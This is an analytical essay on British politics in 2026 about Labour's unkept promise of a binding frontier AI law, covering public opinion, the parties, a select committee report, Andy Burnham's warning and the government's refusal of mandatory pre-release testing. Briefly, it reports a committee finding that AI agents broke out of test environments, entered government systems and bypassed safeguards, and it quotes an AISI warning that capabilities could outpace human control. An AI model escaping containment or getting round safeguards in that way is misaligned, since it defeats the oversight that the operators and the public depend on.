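Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reported that his party had forced him out after mistakes that soured voters' goodwill. A Reuters report in The Irish Times, *After decade of chaos, UK’s ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026), attributed his resignation to heavy losses in the local elections and growing doubts about his ability to govern. Three days before the announcement, Burnham had returned to Parliament by beating Reform in another by-election.

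Labour MPs wanted a leader who could win, and they settled on Andy Burnham. He was the only candidate, with nominations from 379 of the 403 Labour MPs, according to PBS's *Andy Burnham is declared leader of UK's Labour Party* (2026). There was therefore no contest in which rivals might have competed to promise an AI law. The MPs do not seem to have chosen Burnham for his views on technology. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggested that he might be less vocal on the subject than Starmer had been.

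Some parliamentarians did care about the pledge. By May, 93 at Westminster had signed ControlAI's statement calling for binding rules. But an MP risks little by signing a statement, and MPs had almost no opportunity to go further because the government introduced no bill for them to amend or vote down. When they debated AI safety in December 2025, a week after Kendall's evidence, they met in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber where they cannot vote on the topic. The lack of a rebellion is therefore weak evidence that Labour MPs were content. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 was a better opportunity, since MPs vote on the government's programme, but by then the party was preoccupied with Starmer's future.

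### Rival parties and frontier rules

Labour may have escaped punishment for the unkept promise partly because voters who wanted the law had no obvious party to switch to. If so, one would expect the parties that gained from Labour's decline to have said little about frontier AI, and any party that campaigned on it to have attracted people who cared about it.

The Conservatives criticised the delay but did not offer to end it. Osborne Clarke noted that their 2024 manifesto proposed no new AI legislation. In the Westminster Hall debate, their technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, complained that ministers had promised binding rules and then "repeatedly kicked" the can down the road, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). He argued that the uncertainty was damaging public confidence and deterring investors, but he warned against copying the EU. He asked for a plan on education,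 retraining and the growth of the AI industry, and did not mention a frontier AI law. In July 2026 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, said that too much regulation would keep companies out of Britain. "The cat's out of the bag," she added. "We can't control it" (quoted by Koopman (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch*).

The Liberal Democrats came closest to offering an alternative. In January 2026 their peer Tim Clement-Jones called for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers" before anyone builds superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). He also asked whether regulating AI only where people use it gave general AI developers "a free pass". Labour's pledge had rested on much the same argument. The party's technology spokesperson, Victoria Collins, was vaguer than Clement-Jones. In June 2025 she supported an international AI safety agency modelled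 on the nuclear inspectorate, as Westminster Brief records. In December she said an AI bill "or further discussions" were needed, according to Parallel Parliament.

The party gave these positions little prominence in what it told voters. A Liberal Democrat article in New Statesman (2025) promised an "AI revolution that can deliver growth for everyone", with trust at its centre. The party's *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence* concentrates on reducing Britain's reliance on American technology companies. Someone could support that plan without expecting it to make any company submit a model for testing.

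According to Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*, the Greens, Labour and the Liberal Democrats all stressed the need for careful regulation in 2024, especially of frontier AI, while Reform's manifesto did not explicitly mention AI. In September 2026 the Greens went further and proposed a crackdown on AI (Sky News, *Greens propose AI crackdown in new policy push after 'existential' warnings*, 2026). The proposal came after Gorton and Denton, the May elections and the change of prime minister, so it cannot explain any votes in those contests.

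The record fits the explanation reasonably well. Before the summer of 2026, a voter who looked hard could have found Liberal Democrat speeches in favour of binding rules, but no large party had made frontier AI one of its main offers to the public. The explanation has a weakness, though, because voters with no party to turn to can still stay at home or tell pollsters they are undecided. Undecided voters were the largest group that Labour had lost, according to British Election Study data in LabourList's *Why these local election were so tough for Labour* (2026). A few of them may have been disappointed about AI, but any of the government's other troubles could also explain the loss.

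Parties also tend to campaign on what they think will win votes. Because so few people named AI as an important issue, opposition leaders may have seen little to gain from it. If so, the lack of an alternative was largely a result of low salience and not a separate reason for Labour's good fortune.

### Whether voters knew of the pledge

Voters may also have failed to punish the delay because they had never heard of the promise. If so, they would complain often about broken promises in general but hardly ever about this one.

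The accounts of the elections match that pattern. The woman in Runcorn thought Labour had gone back on everything, and the Green voters in Gorton and Denton doubted that it could be trusted to keep any promise. Their examples were about money and public services. The government might have suffered a little more if people had also known about the AI pledge, but it had already lost the trust of many who did not know about it.

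Even people who followed AI policy closely did not always treat the delay as a broken promise. In November 2025 several peers questioned a minister about AI legislation, and none of them mentioned the manifesto, according to the transcript from Westminster Brief. The first peer to speak accused the government of continuing its predecessor's policy of "wait and see", and cited a finding that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws covered it. If peers with a professional interest in AI did not use the pledge against ministers, it is unlikely to have come up often when parties canvassed voters.

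No published poll seems to have asked whether people knew of Labour's pledge of an AI law, or to have included it in a list of promises the party might have broken. Many people shown such a list would probably tick an AI law they had never heard of, because they assumed Labour had broken most of its promises. A better poll would add an invented pledge to the list. If as many people said Labour had broken the invented pledge as the AI one, the pollster could conclude that respondents were guessing.

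### A promise without a deadline

Labour's manifesto gave no date for the law, and a parliament can last five years, so a minister could say at almost any point that the bill was still coming. This probably led critics to accuse the government of dithering, as Spencer did, and made it hard to prove that the government had broken its promise.

Ministers gave several reasons for waiting. In November 2025 the Lords minister said that the government would not speculate about legislation in future sessions, but would tell Parliament about any consultation before a bill. Two months later, when Clement-Jones asked about developers, the government whip Lord Leong said that ministers wanted to "find out what is best before we come up with a solution". He pointed out that they could regulate AI at several levels, from data and infrastructure to the models themselves. Choosing between levels is a reasonable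 concern for a general AI law, but the manifesto promise was already limited to the companies that develop the most powerful models.

The new government kept the possibility open. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that it rejected "tech boosterism" and would use regulation and other measures against serious risks, according to Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026). By 2 December the government planned to seek international agreement first, through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and to introduce domestic legislation later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). These answers let a sympathetic listener believe Labour still meant to keep its promise. On 7 December, Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could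 pass’* (2026) reported the first clear rejection by a senior minister, which came too late to affect any of the elections discussed here.

In July 2024 the chancellor announced that most pensioners would lose a winter fuel payment worth up to £300, and about ten million went without it that winter. Labour's manifesto had not mentioned the payment, so the cut did not break a written pledge, but voters were still complaining about it the following May. The government restored the payment to most pensioners soon afterwards. People seem to have cared much more about losing something they already had than about whether the manifesto had promised it. By contrast, the delay to the frontier AI bill took nothing noticeable away from anyone.

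### Research on broken pledges

Voters appear to punish governments that break promises, but the best evidence is about a government's whole record. *Retrospective Pledge Voting* (Theres Matthieß, 2020) compared pledge-keeping with results in 69 elections in 14 countries and found that governing parties that had kept more of their promises tended to lose less support. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone, as Labour has since 2024, were the most likely to keep their pledges.

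Breaking one pledge in a manifesto of 200 lowers the share that a party has kept by only half a percentage point. But voters do not weigh all pledges equally, and one broken promise about tax could outweigh many kept ones about procurement. The link that Matthieß found may also have other causes, since a strong economy helps a government keep more promises and would probably improve its election results anyway.

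Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning what people read. In *Asymmetric Accountability* (2019), Elin Naurin, Stuart Soroka and Niels Markwat found that broken pledges lowered people's opinion of a government more than kept pledges raised it. This effect would normally hurt a party that delays a popular law. But in such experiments researchers tell participants about the broken pledge, whereas voters have to hear about it from someone else, usually a rival party or a newspaper. The Conservatives could hardly lead criticism of the unkept pledge on frontier AI while arguing against tough regulation.

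The best-known British example of a broken election promise is the Liberal Democrats' pledge on university tuition fees. Before the 2010 election, their candidates signed a promise to vote against any increase, and many posed for photographs holding it. That December, about half of their MPs voted to let universities charge up to £9,000 a year. At the next election, the party's share of the vote fell from 23% to 8%, and it kept only 8 of its 57 seats. The broken promise cannot explain the whole collapse, because many supporters had already left when the party went into coalition with the Conservatives, months before the vote on fees. But it gave opponents signatures, photographs, a date and a sum of money to use against the party, whereas the promise on frontier AI was only half a sentence in a manifesto.

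### Why copyright caused more trouble

Public feeling about AI has caused ministers trouble over copyright. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train models on creative work unless the owners opted out. Paul McCartney and Elton John were among 40,000 people in the creative industries who asked it to reconsider, according to the New Statesman article. There is no good evidence that the row changed many votes, but the government suffered defeats in the House of Lords, lost several weeks of parliamentary time and made some concessions.

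The campaign succeeded partly because ministers had a suitable bill in Parliament and needed to pass it. The Data (Use and Access) Bill was mostly about other things, but peers led by the film director Beeban Kidron kept adding amendments that would have made AI companies reveal whose work they had used, so ministers had to negotiate. They got the bill through in June 2025 after agreeing to publish a report on copyright and AI. They also set up talks with parliamentarians, and two cabinet ministers attended the first meeting with peers that November. The report appeared in March 2026, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) records.

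Copyright campaigners also had the easier task, because existing law was on their side and they only had to stop ministers from changing it. People who want a frontier AI law have to persuade ministers to write a bill, find time for it and defend it against the companies, and any delay leaves them without a law. Musicians and authors also had trade bodies to represent them and could point to songs and books that companies had already used, whereas the people a frontier law might protect from a future cyberattack do not yet know that they would be affected.

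Child safety has some of the same advantages as copyright. In the December 2025 debate Spencer attacked the government's record on AI legislation but welcomed its action on AI-generated images of child abuse and pressed it to close gaps in the rules on chatbots. A few weeks later Leong told the Lords that the technology secretary was looking at what more she could do about chatbots. The Online Safety Act already gave a regulator powers over some chatbots, so ministers could extend it instead of designing a new law. By April 2026 peers were advancing a proposal to make it a crime to supply unsafe chatbots, according to Simmons & Simmons.

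The outcome on copyright even gave Narayan a reason to do without a frontier bill. At Labour's 2026 conference he said that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain, and that the country had in effect already banned superintelligence. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press this was an overstatement. Training on unlicensed work may infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit by the owner, and developers can avoid the problem by buying licences. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad and sold in Britain. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK.

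## Rising worry in 2026 and the refusal of a frontier law

Britons grew more worried about AI in 2026. If ministers had been able to delay the frontier AI bill because few voters gave much thought to AI, this worry should have made the delay harder to sustain. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might advance faster than people could control it, but six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. Advice from officials probably did more than public opinion to prompt Burnham's warning, and the refusal was based mainly on a fear of losing access to American models.

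### How far worry rose

Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons who thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. If Ipsos questioned about 1,000 people each time, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. The share who were excited about these products fell by eight points in a single year, to 29%, while 62% said the products made them nervous. Across all 32 countries surveyed, an average of 51% were excited and 50% were nervous.

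People can lose enthusiasm for AI without becoming afraid of it. Ipsos suggests that people may have cooled on AI because it had not lived up to the hype, and only 35% of Britons felt that it had profoundly changed their daily lives in recent years. Someone disappointed by chatbots could say that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits without wanting Parliament to act on frontier models.

YouGov's poll of 1,287 UK adults on 4 December 2025 dealt more directly with the fears behind the frontier bill. It asked whether they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Three-quarters said they were, but only 29% were very concerned. Because the question said "eventually", people could also say they were concerned about a threat they did not expect for decades.

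The public seemed much calmer when asked a different question. In the summer of 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. English, Posthofen and colleagues report that, on average, 13% chose robots or AI, 14% chose the bees dying out and 61% chose nuclear war. The British figure may have differed from the average. Even so, many people who say they are concerned about AI probably do not count it among the gravest dangers.

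In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI's dangers, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described opinion as moving towards alarm. YouGov's questions had also become blunter. On 10 September it asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026)), and two weeks later it asked how confident people were that AI companies could stop hackers from misusing their models. Pollsters tend to ask about a danger when it is being widely discussed, so these polls may have caught people at their most anxious. Repeating the questions when AI is less in the news would show how much of the worry lasted.

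People kept using AI despite their worries. In YouGov's surveys of late 2025, 33% of Britons used it at least once a week for work or in their personal lives. By October 2026, half used it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. The two questions may have differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
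| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | 46% in 2023 | 38% in 2026 |
| Excited by AI products (Ipsos) | 37% in 2025 | 29% in 2026 |
| Use AI every week (YouGov) | 33% in late 2025 | About 50% in October 2026 |
| Name AI or technology as an important issue (Ipsos) | 2% in January 2026 | 3% in August 2026 |

Across the population, AI use rose while enthusiasm fell, although the Tony Blair Institute had hoped that people who used AI would come to trust it. Some of the new users may be reluctant, using AI because their employers expect them to. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% deliberately limited how much they used AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Because more people now use AI, more would notice if a new model did not reach Britain.

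Only the last row of the table measures how important AI is to people as an issue, and its one-point rise could easily be chance. People became less keen on AI, but there is little sign, at least until August, that it mattered more to them as an issue. Ministers may therefore have felt little extra pressure from voters, which makes the year a weaker test than it first appears.

### What people were worried about

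Much of the worry was about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey of the public that Opinium conducted for the university between 16 and 22 April 2026. Seven in ten respondents were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Half expected something worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest.

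Nearly six in ten also agreed with a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. This figure needs some caution, because few respondents could have worked out such a forecast for themselves and many may be tempted to agree with a number from the head of an AI company. According to King's College London, the full report also notes that many people were unsure or undecided about AI in general.

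*Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) describes strong support in the same survey for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining. Because the survey was about employment, respondents could easily have taken "regulation" to mean rules on redundancies or on replacing staff with software, not tests on frontier models.

ONS figures from June 2026 show a similar range of everyday worries. Asked how AI might make people's lives worse, 81% said it could make fake news hard to recognise, and 77% said someone could use their personal data without consent. About four in ten thought AI could not improve their lives in any way. Only 9% expected it to improve their job prospects, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*.

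YouGov has also asked about regulation in surveys not commissioned by a campaign group. In late 2025, it asked respondents in 12 countries whether they would prioritise "effective" regulation by governments, even if AI progressed more slowly, or freedom for companies to develop AI, even if that left the industry less regulated. English and colleagues report a majority for regulation in every country, including those where people liked AI most. The question is a useful check on ControlAI's polls because both options have a drawback. But the word "effective" makes the first option more appealing, and slower development is only a small drawback for people who already think AI is moving too fast.

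Opinion was more divided on taxing AI. In May 2026, after a technology entrepreneur called for a tax on work done by AI instead of people, YouGov found 47% in favour and 20% against, while a third had no preference. Between 55% and 58% of people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024 supported the tax. Conservative voters were 38% in favour and 27% against, and Reform UK voters were 34% in favour and 31% against. Voters have not divided by party in this way over safety rules. If politicians began to argue about taxing AI or protecting jobs from it, the parties would have something to disagree about and voters would have more reason to follow the issue, but the testing of frontier models might remain as obscure as before.

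### MPs list the gaps

In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still resisting a bill, and some of the firmest pressure to change course came from Parliament. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee had 11 Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. Labour members, including the chairman, Liam Byrne, made up a majority.

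The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it was not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, that a company would disclose an incident, or that anyone would act if AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. The MPs identified ten gaps, including undefined levels of acceptable risk and weak protection for whistleblowers. Survey respondents had supported powers that would address several of these gaps, including independent checks and the ability to halt a release.

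The committee argued for a law on economic grounds as well as the risk of catastrophe. It said businesses and public services would not adopt AI widely unless people trusted it, and that recent incidents had damaged trust. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The committee cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, and presented regulation as a way to get the benefits sooner. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made much the same argument a year earlier.

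The MPs also accepted much of the case against a purely national law. Most of the developers they were worried about are headquartered in America or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Chinese companies increasingly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and no authority can easily recall. The committee therefore recommended combining targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people harmed by AI, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

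### The prime minister's warning

Twelve days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He had received a letter from AISI the day before, and the government published it that afternoon. In one of the passages he read out, the AI Security Institute (2026) said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AI companies were already using their models to help build the next ones, and the institute could not rule out that AI would one day do this without people. It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

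Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. Humans should control AI at every level, and developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The last was that AI should be a force for good, which in practice meant keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he suggested that the experts might work inside the laboratories.

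These principles overlap heavily with the committee's list and with the bill ministers once planned, but they differ in what would make a company comply.

| Gap identified by the committee | Burnham's answer on 30 November |
|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain access to models | AISI offers companies an independent evaluation |
| No independent check on safety claims | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks |
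| No compulsory reporting of incidents | Developers report incidents quickly |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |

Every item in the right-hand column is either an aim for other countries to agree to or a request to companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that the Prime Minister "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" AISI's expertise. He had in substance adopted much of Labour's 2024 promise, but without the word "binding".

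Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would really accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to their leaders directly, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed because AI was accelerating without guardrails. This only partly answered the question, because a company can want intervention in general and still redact an awkward report.

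The domestic measures Burnham announced were mostly about defence. Shortly before the hearing, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), and its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences, and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

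The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the official summary, the bill sets stricter security rules for services that people depend on, such as hospitals and water companies. It extends those rules to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' computer systems, and it gives victims of a serious attack 24 hours to report it. These rules help the possible victims of an AI-assisted attack, while pre-release testing is meant to catch dangerous abilities in an AI model before a customer or a criminal can use them.

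### The refusal of 6 December

The following Sunday, Reynolds was asked on the BBC about a frontier law. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, he said the government understood the public's demand for clear action, but that a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

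The argument about access has some force. Companies build the most advanced models first in America and then, after a delay, in China. If Britain made testing compulsory, a company could comply, release its model late in Britain, or not release it there at all. If it released the model late or not at all, British hospitals, researchers and businesses would have older tools, as would the people who defend British networks, while attackers abroad could use the newest ones. That would matter more in 2026 than when Labour wrote its manifesto because, according to Constantin, AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

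How likely a company is to leave depends on what the law requires. The leading developers already let AISI test many of their models, so the tests must be tolerable. A law that only made this testing compulsory, without letting AISI block a release, would give them little reason to leave a rich market of nearly 70 million people. They would have much more reason to leave if they needed a licence that took six months and that a regulator could refuse. Reynolds's objection is therefore stronger against a strict approval system than against the modest bill that ministers had planned in 2024.

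The European Union's experience partly supports the government. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the leading companies still sell their models there, although some products have arrived months later than in America. But the EU is a far larger market than Britain, and its law does not make developers wait for an official body to test each new model.

Constantin, citing The Guardian, says officials also worried that AISI might lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Engineers may speak more freely to researchers who are there to help than to inspectors who can impose a fine. But if companies would shut AISI out over a law they disliked, they could also do so for other reasons, and the committee's complaint about voluntary access would be right. A separate regulator could reduce the problem by leaving AISI to do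 research, but companies might still fear that AISI's findings would reach the regulator.

Reynolds also said that no country could pass such a law by itself, and that having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is plainly right on that narrow point. Carmakers that design and build their cars abroad already have to meet Britain's own safety rules to sell them there.

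A sales rule would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in California, or a criminal in another country from using one against the DWP. Reynolds is right that Britain alone cannot slow the whole industry or prevent a loss of control. But it can pass a law making developers submit their models for testing before they sell them to British customers, though it would then have to accept how the companies respond. The calls that Reynolds was answering mixed these two aims. On the same programme Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic and a backer of ControlAI, argued for a pause in AI training, which goes far beyond anything Labour had promised.

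An international agreement would serve the wider aim better. America and China both belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, and Burnham hopes that its members will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Companies could not easily avoid common rules by skipping one country. Such rules would also suit developers who want guardrails but fear that rivals elsewhere would ignore them.

Working through the G20 would be slow because members need to reach a consensus, and its declarations are rarely enforceable. Reynolds himself described much of the race as a contest between America and China. Burnham told MPs that the decisive choices would have to be made in the period ahead, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a summit and then for legislation. A country can pursue domestic law and an international convention at the same time, as the committee wanted. AISI is due to publish details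 of proposed international standards before Britain takes over the G20, and Parliament could write those standards into law while diplomats were still negotiating them.

Nearly all of the government's reasons already applied when Labour made the promise. The leading developers were mostly American in June 2024 too, and no British law could have bound a company that stayed out of the British market. The models have since become more useful and more dangerous, so losing access to them and leaving them untested would both do more harm. Reynolds stressed the harm of losing access, and Burnham had described the risks of leaving them untested on the previous Monday.

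### Opinion, incidents or advice

Public opinion does not explain the timing of the government's change in tone very well. Large majorities had wanted AI regulation for years, King's had found widespread anxiety in April, and YouGov reported growing worry in September. Yet Narayan was still playing down a bill that autumn. If ministers had been responding to polls, they would probably have moved sooner, or moved on jobs and fake news, the dangers most people had in mind. Burnham instead talked about AI systems building their own successors.

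That subject came almost word for word from AISI's letter. Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from the institute and from conversations with the laboratories and other leaders. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He mentioned the public mainly as people who needed to have confidence in AI. Politicians seldom admit to following polls, so his account does not rule out some influence from public opinion, but the match between the advice and the speech is strong evidence that the advice shaped it.

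The letter was probably not what changed Burnham's mind. It arrived only a day before the hearing, and he said he had taken considerable advice before speaking. In September he had already promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had begun to hear from various sources that Britain should change its position. The letter seems to have been partly a public statement of what he already knew, released on the day it would help him most.

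Recent cyber attacks probably explain the urgency. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though Burnham did not say how many there were, and organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI. The attack on the DWP gave him an example that any voter could understand, and it explains the reviews of cyber defences better than a letter about self-improving AI does.

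Neither the incidents nor the advice led to a frontier law. In the week before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which was close to what the public had told pollsters they wanted. But companies can refuse to follow a norm, and other officials were warning about losing early access. Ministers could therefore accept that the danger was real and still find support among officials for keeping the system voluntary.

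Reynolds acknowledged the public demand and did not call it mistaken, but he judged that the risk to access mattered more. Another survey showing that eight in ten people want safety tests would be unlikely to change his judgement, because he had already taken that demand into account.
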